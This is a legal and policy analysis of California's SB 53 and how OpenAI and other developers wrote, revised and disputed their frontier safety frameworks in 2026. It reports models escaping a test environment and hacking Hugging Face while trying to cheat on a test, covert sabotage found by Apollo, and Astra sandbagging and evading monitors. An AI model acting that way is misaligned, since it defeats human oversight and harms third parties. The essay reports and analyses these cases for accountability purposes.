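The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

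The revenue test leaves out small companies with powerful models. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, reports that business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected to this and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as their example.

A framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. The term covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A $200 million theft by someone following a chatbot's advice would fall outside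 the definition, both because the loss is too small and because a human directed the crime.

### What a large developer must publish

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and handling of risks from models used only by its own staff. It must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the statute sets no standard for the approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this as a duty to explain "whether and how" a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A company that uses no outside assessors could probably comply by saying so in its framework.

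The developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarise in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It may put all this in a model card or system card. Companies used to publish these cards by choice, but a company that uses one to meet this requirement can now break the law by publishing it late.

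If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model card would have been 22 days late. Google might have argued that an "experimental" release did not count, because the statute excludes access given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model. But it would have struggled to describe a free release to hundreds of millions of people that way.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public has no right to see these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death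 or serious injury.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Changes and false statements

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material modification" or require the justification to be a good one. American courts hold an agency that changes its policy to a higher standard of justification.

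SB 53 also bans every frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about how it has followed its framework. The ban applies wherever the statement appears, so a company could break it in a blog post or an interview as easily as in a system card.

An exception covers a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". The exception would probably protect a company that reported that its filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and later discovered a mistake in the test. It would be much less likely to protect the company if its staff had pointed out the mistake before publication.

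The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone read the statement, relied on it or lost money. Those requirements would defeat most private claims over a safety document.

### Penalties and who can seek them

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

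It is hard to know how a court would count violations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says it "remains legally unclear" what would violate a framework. If a company skipped a promised monthly test for a year, a judge might find one violation or twelve. Even for the smallest company that could owe it, a single maximum penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

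The penalty clause also contains no provision for court orders requiring a company to run a test or withdraw a model. But SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the Attorney General could combine it with consumer protection law.

Employees cannot collect the penalty, but some can report a breach. SB 53 lets staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, and sue if the company retaliates. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a much easier claim than Richard Woolley's, which depended on persuading a court to treat a staff manual as a contract.

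### What legislators cut

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate these companies. His first bill, SB 1047, was broader. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, rising to 30 percent for repeat offences. It would also have let the Attorney General ask for court orders. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on some of their recommendations.

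Legislators narrowed the new bill as well. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also added the good-faith exception, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries.

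Removing the audits probably weakened the law more than reducing the penalty did. The Attorney General can sue a company for skipping a test only after learning that it did, and without an auditor that information will most likely come from an employee, a reporter or the company itself. Outside testers might notice too, but they are among the contractors who lost protection.

Business groups called the bill's $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it would make developers "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks".

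### The company's words and the state's force

SB 53 requires a private company to comply with a framework whose content the company chooses. Joseph Accardi, by contrast, could rely on the Attorney General's regulations because Congress had given the Attorney General power to make them.

When OpenAI writes in its voluntary framework that every covered model "undergoes" certain tests, it may only be describing current practice. In a statutory framework, the same sentence would describe a protocol the company must follow, so the present tense would probably bind it as firmly as "will". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies have rewritten their frameworks, likewise counts present-tense descriptions of practice among the strongest commitments.

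SB 53 also goes further than the statute in the Utah land case. Justice Scalia read that statute mainly as a restraint, but a duty to "implement" and "comply with" a framework is harder to read that way. A court would still have trouble with a framework sentence as open-ended as "closed if warranted".

How much such a law can do depends on what the company writes in its framework. Suppose one developer promises two outside tests of every model and carries out only one, while another promises none and carries out none. The first may owe a penalty, even though it tested more. Lawyers who advise AI companies already had reason to prefer noncommittal wording such as "we may consult outside experts", and the possibility of a fine strengthens it.

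### Lowering a safeguard legally

Suppose a developer's framework requires two independent laboratories to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch, and one laboratory needs another month. If the developer releases its model without the second test, it breaks its framework.

Instead, the company changes "two" tests to "one" on Monday and publishes the new framework, explaining that the second test has rarely changed its conclusions. It releases the model on Tuesday. Because the company has disclosed and explained the change and is complying with the framework now in force, the Attorney General has no obvious case unless the explanation is false.

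The developer might not need to publish the change before acting on it, since it has 30 days to publish. The Attorney General could argue that a company has to follow its published framework until it publishes another. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of the Home Office's secret detention policy, but SB 53 does not settle the point. The developer's transparency report would still reveal part of the change, because it is due on release day and has to cover the role of outside evaluators. The RSP is stricter because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

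Zhu records that Meta openly made roughly this kind of change in April 2026. Its earlier framework ruled out releasing a model that reached the "high" risk threshold in testing. The new one allows release if Meta has strong additional evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's changelog lists the measure as changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". If the new document is also Meta's framework under SB 53, publishing the change with a justification would have been enough to comply.

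Most changes are harder to spot. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent of which weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions, but readers could not tell from it exactly what had changed for 64 percent of the changes. For about half of those, the company named only the general subject. Changes that weakened a commitment went unexplained more often (70 percent) than changes that strengthened one (52 percent).

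The rate did not improve after SB 53 took effect. It was 60 percent for the three earlier revisions and 67 percent for the five later ones, though Zhu cautions that eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused. The exact figures are also uncertain, because Zhu coded the changes with help from language models and no one else independently checked the coding.

Zhu argues that a company can explain why it changed its framework without saying what changed. Zhu would require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. That seems an easy improvement, although it would not stop the developer in the example, which was open about what it had done.

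A legal minimum may also lead companies to weaken voluntary commitments that exceed it. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations".

### The case for letting companies write the text

Supporters of SB 53 argue that legislators do not yet know enough to write the rules themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them choose their methods and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

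Anthropic's experience supports this argument, since a law written in 2023 might have required companies to keep running quick biological tests that became inadequate as Anthropic's models improved.

Anthropic also argued that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Like an agency, a company may openly repeal its rule, but it may not ignore the rule while keeping it on its website. Customers, legislators and rivals can then react to the repeal, though their reaction may not restore the commitment. Anthropic drew plenty of criticism for removing its pledge to pause and did not reinstate it.

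The argument is weakest on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify" and want government bodies to check what companies report. But the legislature removed the audits, and the state mostly receives summaries that the companies write. The report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The evidence may also be hard to compare if every company defines its own thresholds.

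Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report defending SB 53, helped lead the expert group whose recommendations the law partly follows. He has since joined Anthropic.

### When a company keeps two frameworks

SB 53 requires a developer to have "a frontier AI framework" and penalises it for breaking "its own". If a company had only one safety framework, every promise in it would be enforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary framework and another written to comply with the law, so it is unclear whether SB 53 covers both.

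Anthropic issued its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It said that the FCF would be its "compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and that the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy". In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, for dangers such as existential threats, and addresses statutory definitions elsewhere.

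A court would probably accept this division, because the statute requires one framework and Anthropic has clearly identified it. The Attorney General could still reasonably argue that the RSP counts too, since SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and much of the RSP fits that description. In the aflatoxin case, the D.C. Circuit cared more about how the FDA had worded its limit than about what the agency called it. The legislature also told courts to construe SB 53 "liberally". But if every voluntary plan could lead to million-dollar penalties, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing them.

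The ban on false statements largely avoids the problem, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic falsely claimed in the RSP to be using a safeguard, it could be liable even if the FCF is its only statutory framework. Keeping two documents therefore matters much more for promises about the future than for descriptions of current practice.

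Both documents cover AI that automates AI research. The RSP sets a separate threshold for it, based on replacing Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace of AI progress. The FCF lists it as "Tier 2 (Automated R&D)" under "Sabotage and Loss of Control", according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces. The RSP also treats it as a threat to international security and the balance of power, which the FCF's category does not suggest.

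Anthropic has tended to revise the voluntary RSP first and the legally binding FCF later, usually by a few weeks. According to its version history, it clarified the RSP's threshold on April 2, 2026. It revised the FCF's threshold on June 8, issued another version of the RSP on July 8, and brought the FCF's threshold into line on July 24.

If the two thresholds now match, Anthropic has also reached Tier 2 of the FCF, since it announced in November that it had reached the RSP's threshold. California could then enforce whatever the FCF requires at that tier. It could enforce the RSP's plans to do ambitious security research and record all critical AI development only if the FCF also contains them.

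GovAI noticed that Anthropic had dropped its references to cyber operations from version 3 of the RSP without explaining why. The FCF, the legal document, does cover them, as Anthropic (2026) confirms in a July overview of its voluntary commitments. Zhu found that Anthropic also moved commitments on security audits from the RSP to a compliance document without mentioning the connection in its February announcement. Someone who read only the RSP would think the commitments had gone, but they may have become easier to enforce.

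Outsiders can check only part of the FCF's history. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the website that hosts the FCF. The changelog remained, but anyone wanting to know exactly what the company had to do in April 2026 would need the old text.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the act's text as nearly identical to SB 53's, with a few stricter provisions. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The version that New York's legislature first passed allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, so New York, like California, cut its highest penalty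 by nine-tenths. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Its law is apparently the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites. The spread of this model fits the findings of CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviewed state laws up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

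President Trump's administration has tried to discourage state regulation of AI, including through an executive order in December 2025. But an executive order generally cannot override these state laws. Overriding them would take an act of Congress.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of what they have written in their own frameworks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

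The Code of Practice describes one way to meet that duty. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does, while signatories can use the Code for this. Anthropic said it intended to sign, and Meta refused in July 2025.

Signatories must write a safety and security framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code specifies the framework's contents in more detail than SB 53 does. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides a template based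 mainly on these requirements. Anthropic seems to have written the FCF with the Code in mind, since in March 2026 it added levels for harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not mention.

The company still judges what is acceptable, and the Code's language can be vaguer than what it replaces. xAI used to require that its models lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it dropped that limit and wrote, in language like the Code's, that it would determine whether each systemic risk was "acceptable". The old limit was lenient, but an outsider could check it. Zhu found no explanation from xAI for the change, though California law required one if the document is xAI's framework under SB 53 and the change was material.

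Signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months and give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. California's SB 53 allows more time and requires less detail, but the EU updates mainly inform the regulator, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish theirs on their websites.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's timetable set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude's behaviour*. The Act now allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A July 2026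 amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but those belong to a separate part of the law.

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act does not make it an offence in itself for a company to break its own framework. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act, perhaps by failing to reduce a systemic risk. A signatory that ignored its framework would have lost its easiest defence. The EU can impose much heavier consequences than California, but it has a less direct way to enforce a particular sentence in a company's framework.

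### Federal proposals

According to CSIS, the US government's stated goal is a national framework that would override state laws and make compliance cheaper for companies. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state law only if it adopts a federal system at least as rigorous as the strongest measures Anthropic has proposed. Even then, Anthropic wants the override limited to specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators. A system built on such tests would depend less than SB 53 does on what companies choose to promise.

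## The claims that OpenAI broke its own frameworks

SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it wrote, so somebody has to decide what the framework means. That question came up three times at OpenAI in 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and looks for breaches, criticized OpenAI each time.

### February: a condition missing from the sentence

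On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework attaches several duties to that level. One concerns a misaligned model, which might sabotage the company's research or copy itself out of its systems. OpenAI described when it needs safeguards against this in two places:

- In the framework, OpenAI wrote "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by its own staff.
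- In the system card, OpenAI wrote that these safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy".

The system card adds the condition of long-range autonomy, OpenAI's term for a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a major cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI said in the card that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could suggest that autonomy made no difference. It promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions.

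The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI had not yet published a separate framework for that law, so the Preparedness Framework was the obvious one to apply. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported the company's reply that it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said the model had completed its full testing process and, based on proxy tests and the opinion of internal experts, had not shown long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

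OpenAI has some support in the text. The words "in conjunction with" come from the next column of the same table, where OpenAI explains why a model that is good at hacking is dangerous inside the company. It describes a model that combines hacking ability with long-range autonomy and gets around the company's monitoring. This also explains why the High level for biology carries no similar duty. In a second table, OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research and says, as a possible response, that it will require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any main category. That requirement could apply to every High model, or only to a High model that is also autonomous.

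Other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's reading. When OpenAI wanted a duty to be conditional, it wrote the condition into the duty, such as "before external deployment" for safeguards against misuse in biology. It could have added autonomy in the same way. It also listed arguments that a safeguards report might use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. That argument would rarely be useful if OpenAI needed the report only for autonomous models. The more natural reading is that OpenAI has to write the report when it has a High model, and can use it to show that the model is not autonomous enough to be a threat.

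An outside summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had also described the High level for cybersecurity as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

OpenAI applied different standards of proof to two of GPT-5.3-Codex's capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it, while admitting that it had no robust test. The evidence in OpenAI's system card was mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and US government testers saw it make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test by Irregular, an outside security firm.

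If the duty applied, OpenAI had probably not met it. The company monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. It also reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that the model behaved covertly at low but non-zero rates and was highly capable of sabotaging other models when told to.

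### Who decides what a framework means

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a particular model. OpenAI gives nobody the same power to decide what the safeguards mean. In practice the company decides, because the group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them. Gallagher, whose *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's side of the dispute, points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model ships.

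California's Attorney General can sue, and a judge would then have to decide how much weight to give OpenAI's explanation of its own words. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

American law treats an author's reading of its own text very differently depending on who the author is. Federal courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation, a practice the U.S. Supreme Court kept but restricted in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). In the early 1980s, the Department of Veterans Affairs refused disability benefits to James Kisor, a Marine who had served in Vietnam. In 2006 it accepted that he had post-traumatic stress disorder, but it would not pay for the earlier years. Its rule allowed back payment if "relevant" service records turned up, and the department decided that the records Kisor had found were not relevant. An appeals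 court found the word "relevant" ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. All nine justices agreed that the appeals court had to reconsider the case, though four would have abandoned this kind of deference.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a judge must first try to interpret a rule from its text, structure, history and purpose. If that settles the meaning, the rule "just means what it means" and the agency's view does not matter. If real doubt remains, the agency's reading must be reasonable and must be its official position on a subject within its expertise. It must also be a fair and considered judgment, which excludes excuses invented to defend something the agency has already done. A court should not accept a new reading that would unfairly surprise people, for instance by penalising them for conduct the agency had long tolerated.

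The appeals court later ruled against Kisor again. This time it decided that the meaning of "relevant" was clear and that it did not need to defer to anyone.

### The February dispute under Kisor

OpenAI would probably lose at the first step. The duty has no autonomy condition, the surrounding entries show that OpenAI knew how to write conditions, and the list of arguments for a safeguards report makes sense without such a condition. OpenAI's best argument is from the framework's purpose, because the explanation in the next column combines hacking with autonomy. A judge might think this creates real doubt, but an explanation of why a rule exists does not usually limit when it applies.

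If the judge did find real doubt, OpenAI would do better on the next three points. Its reading is reasonable, because a model that can hack but cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape. The company published that reading in an official document, and it knows a great deal about the technical link between autonomy and danger.

It is harder to tell whether the reading was a considered judgment. OpenAI published it five days before Fortune reported the Midas Project's complaint, so it was not simply a reply to critics. But it appeared on launch day, in the document that justified the launch, and OpenAI said it had only recently noticed the problem. OpenAI had never before treated a model as High in cybersecurity, so no earlier practice showed what it had always meant.

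The rule against unfair surprise fits this dispute badly because it mainly protects people whom an agency might punish, whereas OpenAI's reading would have reduced the company's own duties. Outsiders had nearly ten months to read the framework without the condition, but few could show that they had changed their plans because of it. OpenAI could itself claim surprise if the Attorney General adopted the stricter reading, but the argument would be weak because OpenAI had chosen the words and had described the stricter reading in its own system card.

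### Reading doubtful text against its drafter

Contract law gives the author no such benefit. Under California's Civil Code, judges are to interpret language that remains uncertain "against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist". The usual reason is that the drafter could have written more clearly and might otherwise gain from vagueness. Insurers often lose this way because they write policies that customers can only accept or refuse. Judges apply the rule only after the ordinary methods of interpretation have failed.

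In the February dispute, this rule would favour the Midas Project's reading, because OpenAI wrote the framework alone and has called its own wording ambiguous. Such an admission would hurt a company in a contract case, although it would help an agency seeking deference under *Kisor*. If the judge found the text clear, the rule would not be needed, and OpenAI would probably lose anyway.

Neither approach strictly applies. *Kisor* depends on the idea that Congress wants agencies to resolve doubts about the rules it has empowered them to make. California let OpenAI write its own framework, but nothing suggests that the legislature wanted a company to judge whether it owed a penalty. English judges do not defer even to public bodies on what their policies mean, as Mandalia's visa case showed. The contract rule does not strictly fit either, because nobody negotiated or signed the Preparedness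 Framework. A company facing a penalty can also argue that the state must give fair warning of what is illegal, an argument that normally favours a narrow reading.

A judge would most likely start with the ordinary meaning of the words and treat OpenAI's explanation as one piece of evidence. That seems right, because a company that could decide what its own framework meant could deny almost any breach by saying it had meant something else. But always choosing the strictest reading would penalise companies for publishing detailed tables that critics can compare line by line.

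In February, OpenAI could easily have added the autonomy condition to the framework before the launch and published the change with a justification, as SB 53 allows. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt about the rules before the launch. Leaving the old text in place and explaining it away in another document is much closer to what the Supreme Court would not let the Attorney General do in Accardi's case.

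### July: whether an internal model was "Critical"

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. The other was a more capable, unreleased model. Critics asked whether the unreleased model had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

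Under OpenAI's definition, a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could do either of two things. One was to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) "of all severity levels" without human help. The other was to devise and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

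Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the model had probably qualified. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said "a plain reading of it would say yes". But he thought the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face included the most serious kinds, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

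That doubt affects only the first definition, because the second requires no particular severity. OpenAI (2026) used language similar to the second definition about the incident, writing that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". The models had also chosen Hugging Face themselves while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that the test had given the models more than a high-level goal by telling them to look for complex attacks. Its framework defines neither term. On the published facts, the critics had the better argument, though not a conclusive one.

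OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the Critical level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On July 28 OpenAI described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted the model. It also promised to review the matter under the Preparedness Framework after finishing its investigation.

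Later statements indirectly show that OpenAI had not designated the prototype Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) called a different model, Astra, "the first model we are designating at this level". This does not settle whether the prototype met the definition of Critical, because the promise to halt depends on what a model can do rather than on how OpenAI designates it. Deactivating the prototype stopped work on it in any case, but the designation would still matter for judging whether OpenAI should have halted earlier.

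In February, OpenAI had interpreted its framework as requiring misalignment safeguards when a High model also had long-range autonomy. The incident made that interpretation less convenient for the company, because these models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked Nolan, "so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had access to tools. To prove a breach, a critic would still have to show that OpenAI was using one of these models internally on a large scale.

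### What OpenAI did when Astra came close

Astra was a clearer test of the promise to halt. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, it reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and was holding back its largest planned run. Smaller training runs continued. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

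"Halt further development" sounds stricter than that. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical and only could not rule it out. But in February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of the same uncertainty. OpenAI could also reply that the framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" suitable safeguards, which it might do by writing a new standard. But the framework also requires a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards during development, so a written standard alone would not be enough to continue.

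OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, four days after it restarted the large training run. It said then that it had put new security requirements in place and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders cannot easily tell when OpenAI specified a Critical standard, so they cannot tell whether it was ever required to halt fully. The pauses were real and, by the company's account, expensive, but what OpenAI thought necessary at the time shaped them more than the sentence it had published in 2025.

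In that framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

SB 53 probably did not cover the promise to halt by then. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, OpenAI wrote that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. OpenAI defined that document's highest level for cyberattacks, Tier 3, almost exactly as it defined Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but left out the instruction to halt. It wrote that it may approve "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, and that it will not deploy a model if the risk is too high. To enforce a halt under SB 53, a critic would therefore have to argue that the Preparedness Framework still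 counted as a second statutory framework.

### September: the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's third complaint was about the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without the risk tiers the framework describes. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards mentioned the tiers.

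The framework covers the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk as a separate category.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This defence is odd because it makes the Frontier Governance Framework, which is legally binding, sound like a commentary on the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

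A closer reading of the text gives OpenAI better arguments. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which lets it decide that a tier would not be useful. It defined tiers for only three of the four categories. It called its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and suggested that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. It also described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI did not explicitly promise to publish a tier in each system card, so a missing tier does not prove that staff never assigned one.

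Other sentences are firmer. OpenAI wrote that when it decides whether to accept a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It also said that it documents its assessment results in a model report, which it identified as the transparency report SB 53 requires it to publish. If the tiers are part of those results, the public should be able to see them. The Attorney General could ask for the internal records to find out whether OpenAI had assigned tiers and kept them private or had not used them at all. Only a failure to use them would clearly suggest that OpenAI had ignored its process.

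Readers could work out Astra's tier for cyberattacks themselves, because OpenAI designated the model Critical and Tier 3 has nearly the same definition. They could not do this for loss of control, although OpenAI had published relevant evidence. Tier 2 of that category requires, among other things, that a model can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being noticed, and could "sometimes" evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. These results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to say whether evading monitors "sometimes" was close enough to doing so "reliably".

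OpenAI has since revised the Astra card. The card's change log for September 9, 22 and 29 lists clarifications about alignment tests, corrected results on health questions, and new appendices on related models and on OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. The log lists no added risk tiers.

### Three violations or twelve

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the maximum total depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $3 million if each of the three releases without tiers counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the four categories missing from each release counts separately.

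A count of twelve violations is hard to justify, because OpenAI never defined tiers for harmful manipulation and so could hardly have assigned one. Leaving out that category gives 3 × 3 = 9 violations, or $9 million. The total could also be lower than $3 million, because a court might treat the June preview and the July release of GPT-5.6 as one model, which would leave two violations, or $2 million. Counting by release seems most natural, because the framework describes one report for each model and the complaint is that the reports were incomplete.

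These figures are all maximums. A court might consider a missing label for cyberattacks trivial because OpenAI had announced the equivalent rating, but take a missing judgment about loss of control more seriously. Gallagher reports that investors had valued OpenAI at $730 billion, and even $12 million would be less than 0.002 percent of that.

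## California's suit against OpenAI over its safety statements

Unlike the Midas Project, which could only accuse OpenAI of breaking its frameworks, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can enforce them under SB 53. But when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, he relied on two much older laws, and the suit was mainly about the July attack on Hugging Face.

### What Bonta alleges

Hugging Face runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked it over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that experimental models undergoing hacking tests had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, so the basic facts are not in much doubt.

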